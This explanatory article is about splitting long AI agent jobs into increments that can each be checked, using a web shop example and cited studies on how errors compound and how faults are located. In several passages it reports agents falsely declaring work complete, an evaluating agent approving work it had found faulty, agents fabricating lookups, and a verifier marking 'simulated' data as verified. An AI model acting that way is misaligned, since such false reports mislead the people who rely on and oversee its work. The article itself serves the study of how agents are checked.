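# Dividing long AI agent tasks into increments that can each be checked

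## What a checkable increment is, and what it is supposed to improve

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. People now give agents jobs that take hours, such as building an application from a few sentences. An agent can work through such a job in one stretch and leave the testing to the end. It can also divide the job into increments, which are parts that it finishes and that someone or something checks before it begins the next. Software teams have divided their own projects this way since the late 1950s. Advocates of doing the same with agents expect people and automated checkers to find more errors, find them earlier, and see more easily where each one began.

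*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of advice from the AI company Anthropic, describes ways that long jobs tend to go wrong. Agents try to do too much at once and run out of context (the text a model can take in at one time) with the code half written. In later sessions, agents find a partly built product and declare it finished. Agents also often mark features as complete without testing them end to end.

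### One job, planned two ways

Suppose an agent must add ten features to a small web shop that already lists products, has a shopping basket and takes orders. The features are customer accounts, product search, stock levels, discount codes, delivery options, order history, refunds, product reviews, wish lists and a monthly sales report. The shop has four layers: a database, server logic that computes prices and applies the shop's rules, a programming interface (the set of requests other software can make to that logic), and the screens customers see.

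A layer-by-layer plan completes one technical layer for the whole job before starting the next. An end-to-end slice is an increment that passes through every layer it needs and produces behaviour that someone can observe from outside.

| Order of work | Layer-by-layer plan | End-to-end slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database tables for all ten features | Customer accounts, from database to screen |
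| 2 | Server logic for all ten | Product search |
| 3 | Programming interface for all ten | Stock levels |
| 4 | Screens for all ten | Discount codes |
| 5–10 | (nothing left to do) | The other six features, one at a time |

Customers could open accounts after roughly a tenth of the work under the slice plan, whereas under the layer plan they cannot use any new feature until the agent reaches the screens. Slices need not be equally deep. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026), which proposes a way to organise coding agents but reports no trial, defines a slice as touching every layer it requires, but only the parts it requires. Product search, for example, may need no new table.

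Grabowski's worked example is a discount code at a shop's checkout. The slice needs a table of codes with percentages and expiry dates, new columns in the order record, a rule for the total, a request that accepts a code, and a field on the checkout page. Before the agent writes any of this, somebody writes the test that will determine whether the slice is done. The test starts from a fresh copy of the shop with one product at €24.50, a code SPRING10 that takes 10% off and expires tomorrow, and a code WINTER20 that expired yesterday.

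1. A test program drives a browser as a customer would, puts two of the product in the basket and opens the checkout. The page shows €49.00.
2. The program enters SPRING10. The page shows a discount of €4.90 and a total of €44.10.
3. The program places the order. The order record in the database holds SPRING10, 4.90 and 44.10.
4. The program repeats the purchase with WINTER20, then with a code that does not exist. Each time the page reports an invalid code, the total stays at €49.00 and the order record holds no code.
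5. The program buys the same goods without a code, and the total is €49.00.
6. The tests for accounts, product search and stock levels still pass.

The slice passes only if all six items hold. Item 3 is needed because a page can display the right total while the shop stores the wrong one. Item 6 is a regression check, which repeats earlier tests to see whether later work has broken what worked before.

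### Agents, harnesses and checkers

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the agent built around it. The model is a function that turns an input into an output. An agent is a process that calls the model, keeps some state, observes feedback and decides whether to continue, ask for information, validate its progress or stop. A step is one action together with the result the agent observes. A run is all the steps the agent takes on one job.

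The harness is the software around the model. It supplies context, calls tools, stores state and schedules checks, so a rule such as "do not start on delivery options until the discount check passes" belongs there. The word's older uses cause confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that software engineers had test harnesses before generative AI existed, and that in machine learning the word means an evaluation suite. Unlike an evaluation harness, which scores the agent, an agent harness runs it.

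An acceptance check is a test or judgement, fixed before the work starts, that determines whether an increment is done. The checker is whoever or whatever applies it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes three kinds of checker. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. AI models handle open-ended work better, but their judgements vary between runs and need calibrating against human judgement. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. Any checker has to examine the state of the world as well as the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

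People often ask for an "independent" check, and the word covers two separate properties.

The first is that the check can run before later increments exist. The discount check can, because it needs only a basket and a checkout, which the shop already has, and nothing from refunds or the sales report. If the agent had built only the database tables, nobody could run the check, because there would be no page on which to enter a code. An increment can rely on earlier work. *Here's How to "Slice" a Redesign the Agentic Way*, from the software firm Atomic Object, describes how developers cut the redesign of an ordering workflow into seven slices and wrote into each specification what that slice assumed to exist already. Slices 1 to 4 had to be done in order, but slices 5 and 7 needed only slice 2, so the team could merge them early.

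The second property is that the checker is separate from the worker. In a March 2026 post on building applications with agents, an engineer at Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre. In early runs, a separate evaluating agent found real problems and then approved the work anyway. The engineer needed several rounds of tuning to make it reasonably strict, but found this easier than making the working agent critical of itself. These are one engineer's observations, without measured error rates.

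Either property can hold without the other. If an agent finishes the discount slice and runs its own test, the increment has only the first property. If a separate reviewer reads the new database tables, it has only the second, because the reviewer can't yet see a discount work. Some cases are less clear. If the agent misreads "10%" as "€10" and writes both the pricing rule and the test, a program does the checking, but the test passes because it contains the same mistake as the rule.

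### Where the idea comes from

*Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) traces incremental delivery in software to the late 1950s. In the early 1960s, programmers on NASA's Project Mercury worked in half-day cycles and wrote tests before each small addition. By 1976 Tom Gilb, an early advocate, was recommending small steps, each with a clear measure of success and the option to return to the previous successful step, which is close to an increment with an acceptance check. The paper collects projects and opinions chosen to show how long the practice has existed. Its cases include large successes, but it doesn't compare them with similar projects run another way.

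Alistair Cockburn, a software methodologist, called an early form of the end-to-end increment a walking skeleton, a term his site, *Dr. Alistair Cockburn*, dates to 1996. A walking skeleton is a very small version of a system that does one modest job from end to end. It links the main components of the architecture and grows from there. *Start with a Walking Skeleton* (2020) compares this with a later version from the book *Growing Object-Oriented Software, Guided by Tests*, which adds that the team must be able to build, deploy and test the slice automatically. That addition is important for a checkable increment because Cockburn's definition requires a working system but doesn't specify how to verify that it works.

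Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas described a similar idea in *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999). They called it "tracer bullets", after the glowing rounds that let a gunner see where the shots land. In *Tracer Bullets and Prototypes* (Venners, 2003), they explained that the team first builds one thin line of execution from the screen to the database, even if all it does is save the value of a checkbox. The team then adds one feature at a time and makes corrections while there is still little code to change. Hunt said that specifying everything up front is probably cheapest when the requirements are known and fixed, and gave the space shuttle as an example. However, according to Larman and Basili, the shuttle's main avionics software was built in 17 iterations over 31 months because its requirements kept changing.

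The third root is a checklist for requirements. In 2003 William Wake, writing for teams that used Extreme Programming, a software development method, proposed that a good "user story" (a short description of something a customer wants) should be independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable, which he abbreviated as INVEST. Wake compared a whole story to a layer cake and advised cutting it vertically, through all the layers, since a complete database layer has little value to a customer who has no screen for using it. "Testable" meant the team understood the request well enough to write a test for it, and "small" meant at most a few person-weeks of work. "Independent" meant the team could build stories in any order, which Wake conceded isn't always possible. A checkable increment doesn't need that much independence.

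Most of these arguments concern different errors from the ones that worry people who supervise agents. Hunt and Thomas wanted early feedback because customers change their minds once they see the product. Wake wanted each slice to be worth something to the customer. Neither argument shows that slices expose more programming faults. Larman and Basili quote two early writers whose professional opinions come closer to that claim. Robert Glass held in the 1960s that incremental development tests the system more thoroughly, and Harlan Mills of IBM later proposed building a sequence of intermediate systems, each of which a team could verify as correct.

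### Four claims about errors

The claim that increments improve error detection combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. A fault in the web shop shows how they differ. Suppose the agent adds a database column for order discounts that holds only whole euros, so the shop stores a discount of €4.90 as €5. If no earlier step was wrong, this is the first mistake in the run.

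Detection delay is the amount of work done between a fault and its discovery. In the slice plan, item 3 of the acceptance check fails before the agent starts on delivery options. In the layer plan, the agent creates the column in the first stage, but no customer can place a discounted order until the fourth. How much the slice plan shortens the delay depends on the size of the parts and on whether an earlier test uses the column.

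Finding faults earlier doesn't mean finding more of them. The detection rate is the share of faults that a check finds, and the same six-item check would also expose the faulty column if it ran once, at the end of the job. Dividing the work raises this rate only if it changes what gets tested. Writing a check for each feature could produce more specific tests than writing one for the whole shop, or a checker could examine a small change more closely. Dividing the work could also lower the rate. For example, discounts and refunds may each pass alone while the shop refunds the full price of a discounted order.

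Localisation means finding where a fault began, rather than just learning that something is wrong. When every earlier check has passed and the newest one fails, the first place to look is the work done since the last pass. In the Anthropic post, a single agent built a tool for making video games in one unbroken run, and the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to input. The engineer had to dig through the code to find that the link between the character definitions and the game engine was broken, "with no surface indication of where". In a second run, which the harness divided into increments, the evaluating agent's reports were specific enough to act on without further investigation. This comparison rests on one pair of runs. Searching the latest work first can also mislead, because a fault that its own increment's check misses will surface during a later increment and direct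 the search to the wrong code.

Dividing a task also affects the work of the human overseer, who answers for the result. Short reviews of small changes may be easier than one review of an entire shop, and programs can take over much of the checking. But somebody has to write or approve ten acceptance checks, and ten interruptions may take a person more effort than one long session, so better detection could come with more human work.

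### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Work done in increments is checked after every part, while work done in one unbroken run is checked only at the end. Whether the parts are slices or layers is a separate choice, and either kind can be used with either checking schedule. An agent can work layer by layer in checked increments by building all the database tables, having a program confirm that each column returns the values written to it (which would catch the whole-euro column at once), and only then starting on the server logic. Another agent can build the ten features one after another, each from database to screen, with no check until the last is finished.

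Cockburn's *Using Both Incremental and Iterative Development* also leaves open how a team divides a system into increments. It defines incremental development as building parts of a system at different times and integrating each as the team completes it, rather than integrating everything at the end in a "big bang". Its diagrams show a first increment that runs from the user interface to the back end, but its instructions allow a team to divide the system into useful slices of functionality or by "some other useful decomposition".

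Comparing checked increments with an unbroken run therefore can't show whether slices work better than layers. One of the two Anthropic runs was divided into checked increments and the other was unbroken, but the divided run also had a planning agent, which expanded the specification to 16 features, and a separate evaluating agent. Neither run followed a layer-by-layer plan. To isolate the value of slices, a trial would have to give the same agent the same ten features and the same number of checks, and change only how the work is divided.

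## How errors enter and spread in a long agent run

The simplest model of failure in long runs assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the job, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, it completes 100 steps in about 37% of runs, and at *p* = 0.999, in about 90%.

The same formula gives the length of job an agent can manage at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ = *s* and taking logarithms gives:

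*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length.

| Success rate wanted | Steps at *p* = 0.99 | Steps at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lets an agent complete a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so small gains in accuracy on single steps can matter a great deal for long tasks. If the ten features of the web shop took 30 steps each, an agent with *p* = 0.99 would get all 300 steps right about 5% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.999 would do so about 74% of the time.

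The formula assumes that the chance of error stays constant, that it doesn't depend on earlier errors, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first two.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning and very little skill. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Five of the seven models they tried were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

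Accuracy may fall this way because the text in front of the model gets longer and because that text contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to whatever total it had, so an old error didn't automatically make the next turn wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, even when the text is full of mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion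 parameters were almost unaffected by length, but they still made more errors when the history contained errors.

"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, largely did not have this problem. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers aren't sure why. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern, or removing the reasoning from earlier turns, as the harness does, may help. Telling a model to recheck its total at every turn did not reliably fix the problem. Removing older turns from the context helped the non-thinking models, but this is easy to do here because only the latest total matters.

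To study tasks more realistic than adding numbers, Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. They warn that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective.

However, thinking doesn't make the error rate constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave thinking models a chain of sums in which each result feeds the next, and compared the same opening steps in short and long versions of the task. In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b, although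 they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for Qwen3-8B.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long task as a new task, starting from the correct middle value. The model's error rate returned to that of a short task. Of these experiments, this one most resembles dividing a job into increments, but Zhao points out that in practice somebody would first have to verify the middle value. The experiment involved no tools and only one kind of task, so it doesn't show that an agent would benefit as much.

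### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its researchers plot an agent's success rate against that human time and fit a curve. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that these curves may have a simple explanation: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the work would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is the *p*ⁿ formula with minutes in place of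 steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If the rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, rather than the roughly three times that a constant rate predicts.

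Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, in which the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ). The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that the further agents get into a task, the less likely they are to fail in the next minute.

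Zhao shows that this doesn't follow. Each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per minute on half of its tasks and at 10% per minute on the rest. In the first minute, the average failure rate is about 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent is still on course in 74% of the easy tasks but only 4% of the hard ones, so the average failure rate among surviving runs has fallen to about 1.5%, even though the rate within each task never changed. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

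Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent that solves a task once nearly always solves it again, the tasks differ a lot, and that mixture explains much of the apparent decline in the failure rate. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For most of the strongest models, the main analysis pointed to a rising rate. On the newer of METR's two datasets, however, the rise disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length came from timing people. The reanalysis also assumes that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same length, and that assumption failed in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. METR's data therefore can't settle whether the failure rate is constant within a task.

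*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Newer models therefore fail less often per hour of human work, but this trend is little evidence of when in a task they fail. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 23 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of under a minute and a half if *k* = 0.6.

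Nobody has measured which is closer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short and hard to time people on. It adds that METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents did worse on messier ones. So someone dividing a job can't use these curves to work out how short an increment must be before its success is nearly certain.

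### What happens after the first mistake

Time horizons record only whether an agent completed a task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened inside 2,518 runs: 1,851 from TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks at a command line; 565 from SWE-bench, where they fix reported problems in real software; and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. The agents ran on a mixture of models and harnesses. The study compared kinds of work but did not compare ways of dividing a job.

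Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a step as a mistake only if the agent committed itself to something, rather than just looking something up. The step also had to be wrong on the evidence available at the time and lead away from any path that could still solve the task.

In these runs, a step was much more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the next one was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time, about 14 and 11 times as often. Some of this probably reflects difficulty, since a hard stretch of a job would produce several mistakes in a row even if none caused another. But AI models that classified the mistakes also judged more of the later ones to be consequences of earlier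 ones. The share they judged to be new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

This clustering changes what the *p*ⁿ formula predicts. If the software engineering rates held throughout, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. At that rate, the formula predicts that only 25% of 28-step runs (the average length on SWE-bench) contain no mistake. But an agent that hasn't yet made a mistake has only a 3.0% chance of making one at each step, which raises the predicted share of runs without a mistake to about 43%. The average error rate overstates the risk of a first mistake and understates the risk of more mistakes after it.

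How far a mistake spreads depends on which earlier results later work uses. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) inserted one error near the start of a chain of arithmetic stages and counted how many later stages went wrong. The average rose from 0.93 in chains of three stages to 4.67 in chains of seven. They acknowledge that this growth is partly due to the test's design, since each stage takes the previous result as its input. Three kinds of error, including a false value in the context, corrupted every later stage at every chain length.

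The results varied when the agent had another way to get the right answer. When the instructions for a stage were ambiguous, it sometimes guessed the intended operation correctly. When a tool failed, it calculated the value itself, and no later stage went wrong. A single model did all the stages in this experiment, and only the length of the chain varied. The stages of a real job are rarely so tightly linked. In the web shop, a discount column that holds only whole euros would affect refunds, order history and the sales report, but probably not product reviews.

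### Recovery with and without noticing

Agents sometimes repair their mistakes, contrary to the remaining assumption of the *p*ⁿ formula. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, AI models that read the agent's later reasoning found no sign that it had noticed its first mistake. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

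In 84.1% of failed runs from software engineering and terminal work, the last step looked correct on its own, so anyone who read only that step would have seen nothing wrong.

The recovery figures leave out the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing directional, since they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. The overall recovery rate also combines very different rates for different kinds of work. Nearly three quarters of the runs came from TerminalBench, where agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time after a first mistake. In software engineering, they overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time.

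Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the feedback that each environment provides. Suppose the agent in the web shop has created the whole-euro column. A test later fails because the stored discount is 5 instead of 4.90. The agent traces the value back to the column, changes the column's type and reruns the test, which passes. The agent never had to suspect its earlier decision, because the failing test showed that something was wrong and the passing test confirmed the repair. An agent working at a command line often gets much less feedback. It may see that a program isn't behaving as it should and try one change after another without learning which change, if any, fixed the problem.

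*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits this explanation. METR's researchers read through failed runs and noticed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback. Neither study gave the same agents the same tasks with and without tests, though, so other differences between software engineering and terminal work may account for part of the gap. A test also helps only with the faults it exercises, so if every test in the shop used a discount of exactly €5, the agent would learn nothing about the column.

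### Evidence that agents did not use

Even where there are no tests, an agent often has evidence that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It had twice received output that showed what was wrong.

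Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, read 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. Claude followed a written protocol to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, that fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. If nobody checks until the end, a fault that enters this early goes undetected for most of the run. The 18% figure partly reflects how short many of these runs were. In a run of nine steps, which is typical of one of the systems, 18% of the way through is the second step. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

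The most common faults, at 42%, were wrong decisions an agent made despite having adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as an agent claiming to have looked something up when it hadn't.

In 72% of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one of them acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent whose job was to verify the results remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. A checker could often have caught the error by comparing what the agents believed with what they had already seen, without running a new test.

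A checker might not have managed this, because the annotator had read each run to the end and so knew what to look for. All 95 runs had failed, so the sample can't show how often agents in successful runs used such evidence. Wang and colleagues didn't have people repeat the annotation, but in the larger collection they compared the step Claude chose with one that people had earlier marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude's choice was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and later in 11.

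### Locating the first mistake afterwards

Rahman and colleagues tested whether AI models can find where a run went wrong. They built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from their annotated runs and gave it to six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which have since been superseded. Each model read a whole run and named the first mistake, if there was one.

The best model on software engineering picked the exact step in 26.8% of failed runs, and the best on terminal work did so in 32.3%. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best results to 49% and 54%. For a person trying to repair the shop, knowing the right part of the record may be nearly as useful as knowing the exact step.

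Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but the models made opposite kinds of error. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer runs and missed about two thirds of the failures. An overseer relying on either model would need to know whether it tends to raise false alarms or miss failures.

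Training can reduce this weakness. Rahman and colleagues trained a model, Scout, on their annotated runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose models they compared it with, including on scientific tasks that were not in its training data.

Faults seem harder to locate in longer runs. On the scientific runs, which averaged only 10 steps, the best model found the exact step in 63% of failures, though there were only 38 failures. GPT-5.5 missed by an average of 1.5 steps on these runs and by 6.9 on software engineering runs. The two sets differ in the kind of work as well as in length, but Rahman and colleagues report that the models also missed by the most steps on the longest runs within each kind. This gives some reason to expect a checker to locate a fault more easily in a short increment than in a whole job, although the short runs in this study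 were complete tasks, not pieces of longer ones.

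## Dividing the job: end-to-end slices, layers and other cuts

A checker can search a short increment for the first mistake only if the increment ends in something testable, which depends on where the planner cuts the job. The Spec Growth Engine, the source of the discount slice, includes a procedure for dividing coding agents' work. The planner settles a few decisions that every part depends on, builds the riskiest connection first, and orders the rest by risk and dependency. The planner also writes down what each part must provide to the parts it connects to, and marks every placeholder so that it can't count as finished work. Grabowski assembled this procedure from established software practices. It remains a proposal, since neither of the two papers on the engine compares it with a layer-by-layer plan or any other way of dividing a job.

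### Decisions that every part depends on

Before any agent starts on a feature, a person decides how the system will store data, control access, connect to outside services and handle errors. The engine keeps these decisions in one file and adds it to the context of every agent that works on the program.

Grabowski describes what can happen without them. A team builds a product finder one feature at a time, no single feature requires a database, and the product list ends up as 312 lines typed into the code. No single step is wrong, so every feature could pass its own acceptance check.

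For the web shop, the file might require the program to store all money as whole cents, to keep the price the customer paid with each order, and to calculate totals only on the server. The whole-euro discount column would then break a written rule as soon as the agent created it, and an automated check could find it without placing an order.

The list should be short, because a wrong decision at this stage affects everything built on it. The engineer at Anthropic told the planning agent to avoid detailed technical instructions for this reason. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, adds that the guidance in an elaborate plan may not fit what the agent finds when it reaches a step. It concludes that the right amount of decomposition depends on how uncertain the task is.

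There is usually more than one correct way to divide a program. Grabowski (2026), in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine*, built a number-guessing game three times from the same goal, with the same model. The version built by hand with AI help had two components, the supervised agent's version had three, and the unsupervised agent's version had four. All three passed the engine's checks.

### The riskiest connection first

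The first slice should go through the connection most likely to fail. In Grabowski's example of building a shop from scratch, the first slice runs from the checkout through payment to a real data store, and the second adds discounts. If an agent instead builds every feature broadly and fakes the difficult parts, the hard problems stay hidden until the end.

The web shop in this example already takes orders, so its riskiest new connection may be the one that sends refunds through an outside payment company. A first slice could refund one full-price order and leave discounted orders for later. If the payment company doesn't support partial refunds, the agent learns this before designing order history and the sales report around them.

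After that, a planner can list what each remaining slice needs. The next slice should be one whose needs are already met, and among those, the one whose failure would change the most other work. Wish lists need customer accounts, but little else depends on wish lists, so they can wait. The sales report needs discounts and refunds, so it comes near the end.

Even slices that don't depend on each other may change the same files. The Atomic Object team predicted these collisions in its specifications and wrote that whichever slice merged second would adapt to the first. One specification also named a known fault and assigned it to a different slice, so the agent wouldn't try to fix it in passing.

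### Contracts between parts

A contract is a written statement of what a part promises to the parts that use it. In the Spec Growth Engine, it lists the operations a part provides, the rules that always hold, and what happens when something goes wrong. A contract for the shop's discount rule might read:

- **Operation:** given a basket total in cents and a code, return the discount in cents.
- **Rule:** the discount is never negative and never exceeds the total.
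- **Errors:** for an expired or unknown code, return "invalid code" and leave the total unchanged.

An agent working on the checkout sees this contract but not the code behind it. Its context holds the shared decisions, the contracts of the larger parts that contain the checkout, the checkout's specification and code, and the contracts of the parts the checkout uses directly. If the checkout's code uses another part without declaring it, the engine blocks the change.

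The engine also checks for changes that could break a promise. When an agent alters a contract that other parts rely on, neither the altered part nor those that rely on it can count as verified until the change is accepted, normally by a person. The engine compares contracts as text, so it raises false alarms. In the guessing game, Grabowski shortened a specification from 55 lines to 50 without removing any operation, and the engine classed the result as a breaking change because some promises had new wording.

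Contracts are more useful when a program can check them. In *CODESPEC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent trace each requirement through the code, from where a request enters to the result a user can observe. The agent then turned each path into two sets of tests. One set checks that the necessary pieces exist, connect and pass the right data. The other checks the outputs, edge cases and state changes along the way.

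On 30 tasks that added features to existing programs, the agent passed an average of 70.7% of the required tests with these specifications and 62.6% without them. It fully completed 9 tasks instead of 7, and each task cost $0.18 instead of $0.09. The averages have standard deviations of five to six points, so 30 tasks are weak evidence for an eight-point gain.

Wang and colleagues also tested the same design left as text instead of turned into executable specifications. The two versions performed about equally on instructions shorter than 3,000 words. On instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the agent passed 71.8% of tests with executable specifications and 43.8% with text, though few tasks can fall into that group. In one task, the agent using text built most of the pieces but left out connections between them, and passed 56.7% of the tests. These experiments compared kinds of specification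 and did not compare slices with layers.

### Placeholders that cannot count as done

A slice sometimes needs something a later slice will provide. Suppose one discount code is only for first-time customers, but the system doesn't store order history yet. The agent can add a placeholder that treats every customer as a returning one, so nobody gets the discount by mistake. It must not use a placeholder for the rule that takes 10% off, because that is the behaviour the slice must deliver.

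Grabowski calls a permitted placeholder a frontier stub. The agent must record it as an exception and name the slice that will replace it, and the part containing it keeps the status "specified". To reach "verified", a part needs recorded passing tests for its acceptance criteria and no open exceptions. Any later change cancels the test record. In the working version, an agent can request an exception but only a person can grant it, and the exception must have a named owner and an expiry date. After that date, the engine blocks further changes until somebody renews or resolves the exception.

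The Atomic Object team used a lighter method. When an "Add" button had no page to lead to, the developers left a labelled comment for the slice that would build the page. A comment helps the next agent find the gap, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing the program before the gap is filled.

Agents do leave such gaps. In *FullStack-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had several coding agents build websites and tested the server side of each one. OpenHands, a general coding agent, passed 64.9% of these tests when an AI judge looked only at the server's responses, but 35.8% when the judge also required evidence of the right database activity. They also report that agents often used invented data in place of a working server, even when told to build one.

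A "verified" status is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The hand-built guessing game passed all 43 of its tests and every check in the engine, but a reviewing model then compared it with the written goal and found three gaps. For instance, the goal ruled out using the network, but no test checked for this.

### How long a wrong assumption survives

The ten features and four layers of the web shop make a grid of 40 cells. Suppose each cell takes the same amount of work, and the agent makes a mistake in the first one, the database design for customer accounts. The design requires every customer to have a postal address, although the shop should accept customers who give only an e-mail address.

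Under the slice plan, the agent finishes the screen for customer accounts in cell 4. The acceptance check tries to open an account without an address and fails. The agent has done three cells of work since the mistake.

Under the layer plan, the agent spends cells 1 to 10 on the database, 11 to 20 on server logic and 21 to 30 on the programming interface. It builds the accounts screen in cell 31, so an end-to-end check can't find the mistake until at least 30 cells after it was introduced. By then the agent has designed nine other tables and written all the logic and interfaces, any of which may rely on the address. If the agent tests nothing until all the screens are ready, the delay is 39 cells.

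The same comparison applies to mistakes elsewhere in the grid. If the layers are numbered from 1 (database) to 4 (screens), the delay between a mistake in layer *j* and its feature's check is 4 − *j* cells under slices and 10 × (4 − *j*) cells under layers. Averaged over all 40 cells, the delay is 1.5 cells under slices and 15 under layers. If neither plan includes a check before the end, the average is 19.5 cells under both. Slices therefore shorten the delay only if somebody checks them along the way.

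These figures also apply only when a feature's own check exposes the mistake. Suppose instead that the table allows each customer only one address. The accounts check would pass, and the problem would appear only after the agent built the fifth feature, delivery options, and a test of that feature used a second address. For a mistake in cell 1 that the *k*th feature exposes, the delay is 4*k* − 1 cells under slices and 29 + *k* under layers.

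| Feature whose check exposes the mistake | Delay under slices | Delay under layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 cells | 30 cells |
| 2nd | 7 cells | 31 cells |
| 5th | 19 cells | 34 cells |
| 10th | 39 cells | 39 cells |

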